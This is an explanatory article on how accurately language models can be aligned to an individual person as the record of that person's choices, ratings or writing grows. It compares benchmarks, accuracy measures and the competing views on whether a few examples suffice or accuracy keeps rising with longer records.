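# How the accuracy of aligning a language model to one person depends on how much is known about that person

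## Predicting one person's preferences, and how success is measured

To train a chatbot to give responses people like, companies usually start by having people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons, a second model that scores a response by how much people would like it, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Because the single score combines many people's preferences, the chatbot ends up suited to an average. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a group in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like answers with caveats. Training on the pooled ratings favors directness, and the 40% get a worse assistant. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) found similar disagreement when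 people rated responses from 21 language models. In its US sample, even the most widely liked model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice against three randomly drawn rivals.

The alternative is to align the model to one person. The system then needs material about that person, such as past choices, ratings, texts, survey answers or conversations. All the material it receives about a person is that person's *record*. With an empty record, the system can only fall back on the average, but it should do better as the record grows. Researchers disagree about how quickly it improves, where the improvement stops, and whether results from tests on famous people, about whom much has been written, apply at all to a user who has talked to a chatbot thirty times.

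### From a record to a prediction

Most research treats alignment to one person as a prediction problem. The system receives the record and a new question, and it predicts what the person would choose, answer or write. The researcher then compares the prediction with what the person really did. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, in *LaMP*, a set of tests for personalized language models, write the record of a user *u* as a list of pairs:

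P_u = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}

Each x is a past input, such as a paper's abstract, and each y is the output the person produced or approved, such as the title they gave the paper. The *record length*, n, is the number of items the system may use. Given a new x, the system has to produce the right y.

Depending on the study, y can be a piece of text, as in the paper titles, or an answer to a survey question. Survey answers are used in work on *digital twins*, which are language models given one respondent's earlier answers and asked to reply to new questions as that person would. In work on chatbots, y is most often a choice within a *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one the person prefers.

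Reward models handle preference pairs through a short formula, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out. The model gives response *y* to query *q* a score R(q, y), and the probability that someone prefers response *a* to response *b* is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. A *population model*, fitted to many people together, uses the same R for everyone and therefore makes the same prediction for everyone. A personalized model makes the score depend on the record as well, so that one response can score high for one person and low for another.

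Predicting a person's preferences does not guarantee satisfying them, because a system can hold accurate facts about a person and still use them in ways the person dislikes. In the same study, 87 real people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. The responses came from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5. One response in each pair drew on nine entries from the participant's memory profile, and the other used none. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the response with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. The researchers had picked pairs in which memory changed the response substantially, so the result does not cover the many everyday questions where it changes little.

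### How a system uses the record

The simplest method is to put the person's record in the prompt. If the whole record is too long or would take too much computation to process, the system searches it and inserts only the items relevant to the new question, as Salemi and colleagues do.

Another method is to have a model condense the record into a short profile ("prefers brief answers, works in nursing, dislikes jokes") and put that profile in the prompt. This saves space but loses whatever the profile leaves out.

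A system can also fit parameters for the person by adjusting numbers inside the model until its predictions match the record. These numbers may be the weights of a small add-on to the language model or a list that represents the user. Gârbacea argues that such training can change a model's behavior more deeply than a prompt can. But it is hard to scale because, as Salemi and colleagues point out, of the computation and storage that a service with millions of users would need.

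### LaMP and PRISM

Two datasets come up again and again in this field, and they differ in almost everything that matters for the length of a record.

Salemi and colleagues built LaMP's seven tasks from documents and ratings by real people. The table gives the shortest record they accepted and the average record length in the version of the benchmark that separates users.

| What the system predicts | Where the record comes from | Shortest record admitted | Average record length |
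|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two papers an author cites | The author's own papers | 50 papers | 91 |
| Which of 15 tags a viewer gives a movie | MovieLens tags | 5 movies | 159 |
| How many stars go with a review | Amazon reviews | 100 reviews | 188 |
| The headline of a news article | HuffPost articles by one journalist | 4 articles | 287 |
| The title of a scholarly paper | The author's own papers | 50 papers | 90 |
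| The subject line of an email | The Avocado collection of emails | 10 emails | 81 |
| A tweet in the user's own style | Tweets by one user | 10 tweets | 18 |

The benchmark has two versions. One tests the system on later items from people it has seen in training. The other tests it on people absent from the training data, which Salemi and colleagues describe as personalization for new users. That description can mislead, because the system still has a full record for each of these people, which for a reviewer might be 100 reviews.

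Salemi and colleagues acknowledge two further limits on how far a LaMP score can be trusted. First, they score the writing tasks with ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between the generated text and the original. A headline that the journalist would have been equally happy with scores badly if it uses different words. Second, most of the documents are public, so they may have been in a language model's training data. The benchmark includes the Avocado emails because access to them is restricted. This concern is greater for famous people, since the training data may already contain a good deal about them. The published scores came from FlanT5 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

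PRISM, a dataset from Kirk and colleagues, records what people think of chatbot responses. In November and December 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and how they wanted a language model to behave. Of these, 1,396 then had 8,011 conversations with models, an average of 5.7 each. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses to rate at each later turn.

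These participants are all real people and far more varied than the scholars and journalists in LaMP, but their records are short. All are English speakers on a crowdwork platform, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that using a slider adds noise to the ratings. They also asked participants to make about six conversations in ten about their values or something controversial. People probably differ more on such topics than on recipes or spreadsheets, so the potential gain from personalization may be smaller in ordinary use than in PRISM.

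### Cold start and the learning curve

A *cold start* occurs when a system must serve a person it has little or no data about. Every user begins this way, and a PRISM participant with six conversations is still close to a cold start. The usual remedy is to use data from other people. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this approach, in which a system must use a large store of interactions with earlier users to serve a new user with a short history. The users are simulated, each with a different weighted mixture of ten reward models, so researchers can create as many as they like.

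A *learning curve* plots a system's accuracy on new questions about a person against the length of that person's record, showing how the system moves away from a cold start. Researchers can produce one with a *truncated-record test*, in which they take people with long records and show the system only the first n, the latest n or a random n items from each.

Overlaying the curves from different studies does not show how many items are enough, because the studies count different things as an item. An item may be a click, a preference pair or a product review. In the interview study *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), it is a conversation of about two hours, with a transcript of 6,491 words on average.

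Even within one dataset, the count depends on which unit the researcher chooses. The average PRISM participant has about 6 conversations, containing about 19 turns and 49 rated responses. These can yield up to 48 preference pairs, since four rated replies to one prompt can be paired in six ways. A curve that levels off at 6 conversations and another that levels off at 48 pairs might describe the same amount of evidence. The 48 pairs are also worth less than 48 separate judgments, because the six pairs from an opening prompt rest on only four ratings.

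Retrieval also causes confusion about record length, because some studies plot accuracy against the number of items the system puts in the prompt. If a system searches ninety papers and puts only the most relevant one in the prompt, its record length is still ninety. Such a plot shows how much of a long record the system needs to read at once, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the system would be for a person who has written only one paper.

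### What an accuracy figure means

Measuring accuracy takes as much care as measuring how much is known about the person. In an invented test with 1,000 new preference pairs, tossing a coin gets 50% of them right. A population model, which predicts what people in general like, gets 60%. A personalized model that uses each person's record gets 68%. When the same people judge the same pairs again later, they repeat their earlier choice 80% of the time.

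That last figure is the *self-consistency ceiling*. People contradict themselves, out of inattention or because they hardly care which response they get, and it would be unreasonable to expect a model to agree with them much more often than they agree with themselves. Many studies therefore divide the model's accuracy by the person's self-consistency, which gives the *normalized accuracy*:

68 / 80 = 0.85

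A different calculation starts from what the population model can already do. The *share of the attainable gain* is the improvement over the population model, divided by the distance from the population model to the ceiling:

(68 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 8 / 20 = 40%

| Predictor | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.63 | below zero |
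| Population model | 60% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Personalized model | 68% | 0.85 | 40% |
| The same person, asked again | 80% | 1.00 | 100% |

A score of 0.85 of human self-consistency can overstate how much a model has learned about a person, because the population model reaches 0.75 with no knowledge of the person and random guessing reaches 0.63. If the 1,000 pairs had been less divisive, so that the population model scored 66% and the other figures stayed the same, the personalized model's normalized accuracy would still be 0.85. But its share of the attainable gain would drop to 2/14, or 14%, because nearly all of its success would come from predicting preferences that most people share.

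Real figures can be close to the invented ones. In 2024, Park and colleagues asked 1,052 adults questions from the General Social Survey, a standard US survey of attitudes, then repeated the questions two weeks later. Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Predicting the sample's most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, a normalized accuracy of 0.75, even though this method makes the same predictions for everyone.

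Normalized figures are nonetheless quoted more widely than raw ones. An earlier version of that study became known for a result of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a normalized figure, not the rate at which the models matched people's answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins with a raw accuracy of 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the human benchmark. A reader would also need a population model's score on the same questions to learn how much of either result came from the individual's record.

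The share of the attainable gain depends on which population model the researcher picks, and a weak one makes any personalized system look good. The share is also sensitive to errors in the ceiling. If the people in the invented example had repeated only 75% of their choices, the same personalized model would have scored 53% instead of 40%.

### How firm the ceiling is

For preference pairs the ceiling may be much lower than 80%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 57% to 79%. The team then tested its predictors only on pairs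 with a strong preference, which is a sensible way to remove noise, but the resulting accuracy figures do not carry over to everything a person might be asked to judge.

The word "ceiling" is also a little too strong, because a model's accuracy can exceed a person's self-consistency. If a person picks response *a* eight times out of ten when asked about a certain pair, two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always predicts *a* is right 80% of the time. This calculation assumes that the person's answers vary randomly around a settled preference, and it no longer holds if people have changed their minds for good between the two sessions. Self-consistency is best read as a benchmark, and a normalized accuracy slightly above 1 need not be a mistake.

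Simulated users can answer with perfect consistency, which makes their results hard to compare with those from real people. Each user in the benchmark by Zollo and colleagues is a fixed scoring formula that gives the same verdict every time, so its self-consistency is 100%. An accuracy of 75% would be 25 percentage points below that, but only 5 points below the self-consistency of real people who repeat their answers 80% of the time.

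### Partial credit and correlation

Some studies give partial credit for predictions that are close to the real answer. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions, scores questions with two possible answers as right or wrong. For numerical questions, it divides the distance between the predicted and real answers by the range of possible answers, then subtracts the result from one. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person said 5 scores 0.83, compared with 0 under exact matching. By this mixed measure, participants' self-consistency was 81.72%.

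Partial credit can give a high score to a model that always guesses the middle of the scale. On a seven-point scale, a predictor that always says 4 never scores below 0.5. If people's real answers are spread evenly over the scale, it averages 0.71, compared with 0.14 under exact matching. An accuracy of 70% can therefore be a respectable result in a study that uses exact matching, but worse than a constant guess in one that gives partial credit.

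*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports the correlation between predicted and real answers across people, alongside accuracy, as a sign of whether the twins pick up differences between individuals. A predictor that gives everyone the same answer has no correlation with the real answers, even if its accuracy is high. Correlation ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so a twin that places every person exactly one point too high on the scale correlates perfectly with their real answers but never gives a correct one.

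## The view that a few examples are enough

Some researchers expect the learning curve to rise steeply and flatten early, after thirty items or fewer. They assume that a handful of traits, such as a liking for short answers, formal language or practical detail, could explain most of the variation in people's tastes in chatbot responses. If so, a system can learn the traits from thousands of other people and then only needs to find out where a new person stands on each one. Similarly, an optician can fit glasses in a few minutes because eyesight varies in a few known ways and the test measures those.

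Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, build their method on this assumption and cite research that sorted musical tastes into five factors. They need 10 to 20 answers to place a new user. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, put the figure at about 30 comparisons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, settled on three, the lowest of these numbers.

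### How much a short record is worth

Suppose people differ in only one trait, such as how much detail they like. Each person has a true value, and these values have mean μ and variance τ² across the population. Each item in the record, such as a rating of one response, equals the person's true value plus noise with variance σ². The noise includes the effects of inattention and of anything peculiar to the question, such as the person already knowing half the answer.

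After n items, the system has two numbers to go on. One is the mean of the person's own items, x̄, whose error has a variance of σ²/n. The other is the population average, which misses individuals by a variance of τ². The natural estimate mixes them:

estimate = w·x̄ + (1 − w)·μ

Its expected squared error is

w²·σ²/n + (1 − w)²·τ²

This error is smallest when w·σ²/n = (1 − w)·τ², and solving for w gives

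w = n / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

With this weight, the remaining error is (1 − w)·τ². A system that knew nothing about the person would have an error of τ², so w is also the share of the variance between people that the record explains. When n equals κ, the record explains half of that variance.

If κ = 9, the noise in one item has nine times the variance of the trait. Two items from the same person would correlate at only 0.1, so a single item is weak evidence. The share still grows, as the middle column of the table shows.

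| Record length (items) | Share explained, one trait | Share explained, ten traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

The right-hand column covers the case where people differ in ten independent traits and each item gives information about only one of them. Thirty items then provide three per trait, and 3/(3 + 9) is 0.25, the same as if κ were ten times as large. A real comparison between two responses usually gives a little information about several traits at once, but that information is divided among them, so the result is roughly the same.

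These shares must be converted to give accuracy rates. If the true values follow a normal distribution, a system that guesses which side of the average someone is on will be right with probability ½ + arcsin(√w)/π. After 30 items, it will be right 84% of the time with one trait and 67% of the time with ten.

Two researchers could therefore accept the formula, agree on how noisy people's answers are, and still disagree about how accurately a model can be aligned to a user after thirty interactions. The dispute is largely about how many traits people differ on. The relative importance of those traits also matters. If two of the ten traits accounted for most of the differences between people, accuracy would rise quickly at first, then slowly as the system learned the other eight.

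The formula also requires that the traits to look for be known in advance and that a person's position on them stay the same from one topic to the next.

### Learning the traits from other people

*Reward factorization* is a way to find the traits without anyone naming them. It needs a large set of comparisons in which each label includes an ID for the person who gave it. Ordinary reward modeling discards these IDs.

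From these comparisons, the system learns a set of J *reward features* that everyone shares. A neural network takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs J numbers, φ¹(x, y) to φᴶ(x, y). At the same time, the system learns J weights for each person, λ¹ to λᴶ. A person's score for a response is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = λ¹·φ¹(x, y) + λ²·φ²(x, y) + … + λᴶ·φᴶ(x, y)

and the sigmoid turns score differences into probabilities as before.

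In an invented example, responses are scored on two features, brevity and warmth, and people differ only in the weights they give them. Response *a* scores 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth, while response *b* scores 0 and 1. If someone's weights are 2 for brevity and 1 for warmth, *a*'s weighted total is one point higher than *b*'s, and the model predicts a 73% chance that they will choose *a*. If the weights are reversed, *b* leads by one point and the chance of choosing *a* falls to 27%.

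Features and weights are hard to learn together because they are multiplied by each other. Doubling every feature and halving every weight changes no prediction, so the data can't determine which version is right. To deal with this, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, arranges the labels in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. It then extracts the strongest patterns from the table using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique. Training starts from these patterns, and a penalty on large weights keeps the solution stable.

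For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the J weights. This is logistic regression, a routine problem with a single best solution. The penalty on large weights has a similar role to the term (1 − w) in the formula above. It keeps the weights close to their default when the person has given only a few answers, and has less effect as they give more. The fitted weights can then steer a language model without retraining it, for example by picking the highest-scoring response from several candidates.

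The method relies mostly on other people's data. Barreto and colleagues, who proposed the same design at about the same time, derived a bound on its prediction error. One part of the bound shrinks only as the number of raters grows, however many comparisons each rater makes, because a fixed group may lack some of the tastes that newcomers have. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different randomly drawn person.

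They also tested whether a system could skip this stage and take its features from an ordinary reward model trained on pooled labels. Refitting the last layer of such a model to ten comparisons from a new user did not make it more accurate. Apparently, training on pooled labels doesn't preserve the features on which people disagree.

### Results after ten to thirty comparisons

Most of the evidence for reward factorization comes from simulated users. For a dataset called Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise or formal responses. For a second dataset, they took prompts and responses from PRISM and added judgments by language models, because the method requires different users to judge the same responses and PRISM's participants had not done so. Their reward model was a small version of Qwen 2.5, with half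 a billion parameters.

With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF scored 10–15% higher on AUC-ROC than a single reward model shared by all users. AUC-ROC measures how reliably a model ranks preferred responses above rejected ones, and guessing scores 50%. A separate reward model for each user, trained only on that user's answers, did badly and needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. That comparison is good evidence for using patterns in other people's preferences, but the baseline is weak, since few people would expect a reward model to learn much from ten examples alone.

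On Attributes, PReF scored 77% after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. The second five answers added six points and the next ten added only two, which is the early flattening we would expect if a few examples are enough. PReF chose its questions to be as informative as possible, so it would take more answers to reach the same accuracy using whatever answers a user happened to give.

Each PRISM participant had written instructions for how a model should behave, so PReF could be compared with simply asking people what they want. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time after 5 answers and 80.2% after 10. Language models judged these comparisons too, so the result shows only that simulated choices can be more informative than a written self-description.

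Using the PRISM prompts and 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found that increasing J, the number of features, beyond six brought little improvement. Six dimensions may cover most of what people disagree about. It is equally possible that 40 answers are too few to estimate more than six weights well, in which case a longer record would justify more features. The singular values of the training data also dropped off at about six, which supports the first explanation, though language models produced most of the labels in that data.

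Barreto and colleagues gave their simulated users more varied tastes. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, from its length to its number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each one. They didn't give these features to their system, built on Google's Gemma 1.1 2B, so it had to learn its own. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their choices. It adapted well with 30, and further examples raised accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance. Both are old models now, and a preference about the number of adverbs would be hard to guess.

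### Teaching a model to read short records

A system can also pick up the traits without an explicit list of weights. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *FSPO*, short for few-shot preference optimization. Each round of training draws one user, puts a few of that user's preference pairs in the prompt, and adjusts the language model to favor the response the same user preferred on a different question. After training on many users, the model should be able to use a few pairs from someone new to favor the responses that person would prefer. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn. The model again learns how tastes vary from the people in the training data.

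Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them. One task was to write reviews for users who wanted them positive or negative, and concise or verbose. With four examples from a user, the trained model's reviews beat those of the same model without this training 78.4% of the time for kinds of user it had met in training, and 71.3% for kinds that fell between those. With eight examples, the rates were 80.4% and 73.6%, a gain of about two points. Having the model write a description of the user before responding raised the eight-example rates to 92.3% and 84.6%, a much larger gain than doubling the number of examples had produced.

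A harder task used 1,500 simulated personas and open-ended questions. The model won 82.6% of comparisons, or 90.3% with the written description. Giving the untrained model the persona's true description resulted in a win rate of 90.9%, so the few examples supplied almost everything in that description. However, some of the advantage over the untrained model was unrelated to individuals, since an entry labeled only with the training objective, and apparently using no personal examples, already won 72.4%.

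### Borrowing from similar users

Online shops have long recommended products by finding customers with similar purchases, and the same idea works for preference data. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) builds a network that connects users to the responses they liked or disliked. The system represents each user's position in the network as a list of numbers, computed from the responses the user judged, the other people who judged those responses, and so on outwards. Two users can therefore be close together even if they judged none of the same responses.

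When a new user arrives, the system looks up people who liked the same responses and checks how well each of them would have predicted the newcomer's choices. It then places the newcomer at a weighted average of their positions, without any retraining. Choi and colleagues tested this on 100 new simulated users, with reward models built on Gemma 2B. In the table, the "perfect grouping" column is for a model that was given each user's group and all of that group's labels.

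| Dataset | Annotations per new user | Same model for everyone | CoPL | Perfect grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 (two kinds of user) | 8 | 62.82% | 63.92% | 64.66% |
| UF-P-4 (four kinds of user) | 16 | 55.65% | 61.62% | 61.33% |

CoPL's accuracy was within a point of that of perfect grouping in both cases, and higher in UF-P-4. Eight annotations were about enough, and more brought modest gains. The improvement in UF-P-2 looks tiny because the two kinds of user agree about most pairs. For users already in the training data, the common model got 74.5% right where the two kinds agreed and 49.9% where they disagreed, about the same as random guessing.

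Zollo and colleagues tested borrowing examples from other users in a setting more like a chatbot service. Each of 1,000 new simulated users had a history of five random prompts, which usually had little to do with their new question. A database held 50 prompts from each of 10,000 earlier users. The system found the 20 earlier users whose preferences were most similar to the new user's, picked the three examples from their histories that best matched the new question, and showed them to Llama 3 8B. With the best of three ways of measuring similarity, this worked slightly better than using the new user's own history.

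Even the slight gain is hard to interpret. The borrowed examples came from a pool of 1,000 prompts and the user's own from a pool of five, so the borrowed ones were bound to fit the topic better. The examples were also responses by stronger models. In a related experiment, Llama improved even when the examples were the responses the user had liked least, mislabeled as favorites. A weak model evidently benefits from examples of good writing, no matter whose taste they reflect.

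### Simulated users with few dimensions

The main objection to all this evidence is that the researchers built the users and made them differ in only a few ways. A method that assumes people differ in only a few ways will naturally do well on such users. Singh and colleagues point out that n choices between two options can distinguish at most 2ⁿ users. Identifying one of N simulated users therefore takes at least log₂ N choices, even if every choice is perfectly informative.

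| Simulated users | Different kinds | Fewest choices that could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 2 | 1 |
| UF-P-4 | 4 | 2 |
| Attributes | 84 | 7 |
| Users who like or dislike 13 features | 8,192 | 13 |

On this view, CoPL's success with eight annotations in UF-P-2 is unsurprising. The system only had to determine whether a user cared more about helpfulness or honesty, and one well-chosen pair could have been enough to do that.

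Ten weights completely describe each user in the benchmark by Zollo and colleagues, though it seems richer because its ten reward models can be mixed in unlimited ways. At the setting used in the experiments, a user's largest weight averages at least 0.7, so most users resemble one reward model with a little of the others mixed in.

Simulation also removes noise, which lowers κ and makes the curve rise faster. The users with 13 likes and dislikes always choose the response with the higher score. Singh and colleagues took steps to make their personas consistent. Where a description left a choice open, a language model chose at random and added a detail to the description so that later choices would agree. This cut the average entropy of the labels, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13. If every pair had the lower value, a persona would repeat its choice about 94% of the time.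 The real people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated theirs 68% of the time. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed with one another too much, because meta-learning needs users to have something in common.

These choices are reasonable for developing a method, and the researchers are open about them. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users behave like people. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs used to test whether computers can tell 120 breeds of dog apart. Hardly anyone needs that skill, yet progress on ImageNet led to progress on useful tasks. They also put survey questions to their simulated population and found that its mix of answers resembled that of the US public more closely than the answers of several language models did. This supports the population as a whole, but it doesn't show that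 ten numbers can sum up a real person's tastes, because a population can have the right mix of answers even if the individuals in it are nothing like real ones.

Barreto and colleagues tried to get closer to real preferences by using eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on human judgments, in place of users. The system trained on all but one and then adapted to the last with 50 examples. It matched or beat the common model in most cases, although the test included only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority. Because each reward model is itself an average over many people, its scores probably follow a smoother pattern than any individual's preferences.

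### Results with real people

The best reply to the objection is that some of these systems also work for real people. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and asked each to pick the response they preferred in 30 pairs. They used the first 15 choices to estimate the person's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one was a GPT-4o response and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

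The reward features in this experiment came from the Attributes dataset, so language models playing made-up users had supplied all of them. The features must have had something to do with real tastes, because otherwise 15 choices could hardly have helped. Singh and colleagues got a similar result after training only on synthetic preferences. They recruited 50 people through the crowdwork platform Prolific, collected some preference pairs from each, and tested the model on 11 questions. Participants preferred its responses to the untrained model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained conventionally on the same data 72.3% of the time.

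Both studies suggest that simulated traits carry over to real people to some extent. How far is less clear, partly because the win rates don't isolate the effect of the person's own record. Both studies compared personalized responses with those of an unpersonalized model, so any change that most people like would count as a success. A stricter test would compare each response with one adapted to a different participant. Singh and colleagues also avoided questions about values and politics, and asked for the kind of advice a recommendation service might give, such as travel advice. A few traits may help a lot with such questions but less with others. Their win rate with real people was well below the 82.6% or more that the method achieved with simulated users.

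Zhang and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, from choices people had already made while using chatbots. Their system, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, writes a short description of a user from three of that person's past preference pairs. It then writes weighted criteria for judging answers to the current question and scores both responses. The criteria can change with the topic, because Zhang and colleagues doubt that a small, fixed set of dimensions can capture what people want. Someone may prefer brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. They agree with the other teams that a short record is enough, but disagree about why.

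They tested the system on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and on 720 PRISM participants. Other researchers had already narrowed both groups to people whose preferences seemed suited to personalization, so the gains may be larger than they would be for typical users. The common model in the table is a fine-tuned population model.

| Real users | Common model | Three preference pairs | Gain |
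|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (131 people) | 67.2% | 72.7% | 5.5 points |
| PRISM (720 people) | 63.3% | 65.3% | 2.1 points |

The gains are modest, and smallest in the larger and more varied group. Averaging eight separate assessments per response gave 65.8% accuracy on PRISM, and adding assessments based on four similar users raised this to 67.5%. Relying on eight similar users alone, however, reduced accuracy to 57.7%, well below the common model. If PRISM participants fell into a few clear types, as the users in UF-P do, similar users should have predicted a person's choices much better than that.

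Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of pairs for the Chatbot Arena users, so theirs is the only one of these studies with a learning curve for real people.

| Preference pairs per user | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 |

With only one or two pairs, the system did worse than the common model's 67.2%, which weakens what at first looks like the strongest support for the view that a few examples are enough. A service would have done better to ignore the record until the third pair arrived. Under the formula n/(n + κ), each new item should also add less than the one before, yet the third pair added eight points and the second only five. Zhang and colleagues explain the larger gain by saying that three choices are the minimum for seeing whether a preference is consistent. But they trained a separate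 version of the system for each number of pairs, so the differences may partly reflect how well each round of training went. With standard errors of around two points, chance could also account for some of the jump. The results stop at four pairs, so they can't show whether the leveling off after the third would last if the record grew to thirty or three hundred.

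## The view that accuracy keeps rising with a longer record

An accuracy curve that stops at four preference pairs, or even at forty, can look flat while much about the person remains to be learned. The case for longer records starts from the difference between preferences that many people share and those particular to one person. Many people like short answers or a formal tone, so a system that has learned these preferences from others can detect them after a few choices. But someone may also want proofs laid out in a certain order, distrust one newspaper and hate replies that end with a summary. None of these helps to predict the others, and each shows only when a question happens to touch on it.

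Applying the one-trait formula twice puts numbers on this argument. Suppose half of the variance between people comes from their type, for which κ is 5. The other half comes from individual quirks, for which κ is 200 because any one item reveals so little about them. If the system can estimate the two parts separately, the share of the variance that a record of n items explains is

½ · n/(n + 5) + ½ · n/(n + 200)

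| Record length (items) | From type | From quirks | Total share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 300 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

With these invented numbers, accuracy climbs quickly, slows by 30 items, and eventually reaches 0.91. Nearly all of the gain after 30 items comes from the quirks. A researcher who stopped at 30 items might conclude that accuracy was about to level off at a little over half. How much a long record adds in practice depends on how much of the difference between people is quirk rather than type.

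The method can also flatten a curve if the record is too long for the model to read, a search picks the wrong items, or a written profile leaves too much out. In these cases, the record still contains useful information that the system fails to use. This explanation is easy to test, because changing the method should change the shape of the curve for the same people and records.

### Personality from Facebook Likes

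The best-known curve of this kind comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), which predates today's language models. The study compared computers with people as judges of personality. The computer's record of a person was their Facebook Likes, each a single click showing approval of something such as an artist, a film or a brand. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire, and friends or relatives had also judged the personality of some of them.

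The University of Cambridge reported in *Facebook's Infection* how many Likes the model needed to judge someone more accurately than the people around them could.

| Human judge | Likes the model needed to do better |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or roommate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Husband or wife | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the model to beat everyone except a spouse. Its accuracy must have kept rising after 150 Likes, since it overtook relatives at that point and spouses only at 300. The thresholds don't show how steeply it rose, because spouses might be much better judges than relatives or only slightly better.

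This result has little to do with quirks, although it looks like strong support for long records. For most of its comparisons, the study used the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits, so the model had to estimate only five numbers per person. It needed hundreds of Likes because each one is a weak clue. For example, people who like Salvador Dalí or TED Talks tend to be open-minded, according to Quartz's *Facebook data know you better than your own mother*, but plenty of people who like TED Talks are presumably no more open-minded than average. In the formula, κ is high because of this noise, even though the number of traits is small. A considered choice between two chatbot responses may carry more information than a Like, so 300 Likes could correspond to far fewer preference pairs.

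The study also predicted how people describe themselves, which is quite different from predicting what they will choose. More recent studies use language models to try to predict people's decisions, ratings and writing.

### Three curves from the same traders

*BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the public trading records of Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as elections and interest rate decisions. It covers 2,000 wallets (pseudonymous accounts), with data up to December 2025. A wallet usually belongs to one real trader, but some people have several, and software may control others.

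In separate tasks, the models predicted which side of a market a wallet would end up on, which Yang and colleagues call its belief, and whether the wallet's next transaction would be a purchase or a sale. Without any history, the predictions were right 53.1% of the time for beliefs and 52.9% for trades, little better than chance. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4, reached 73.2% for beliefs when given a written profile of the wallet, and 75.4% for trades when given a list of the wallet's recent transactions.

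For 100 of the wallets, Yang and colleagues also varied how much history the model saw. Belief accuracy jumped with a modest amount of history, which provided much of the benefit. With very long histories, the profiles became worse at predicting how one-sided a wallet's final position would be, probably because a short profile can't adequately summarize hundreds of varied bets. Accuracy on trades rose more steadily than accuracy on beliefs when the model read the transactions themselves, and it was highest with the full history. With profiles, accuracy on trades also rose as the history grew but stayed lower, and it barely changed when the model relied on examples from similar wallets.

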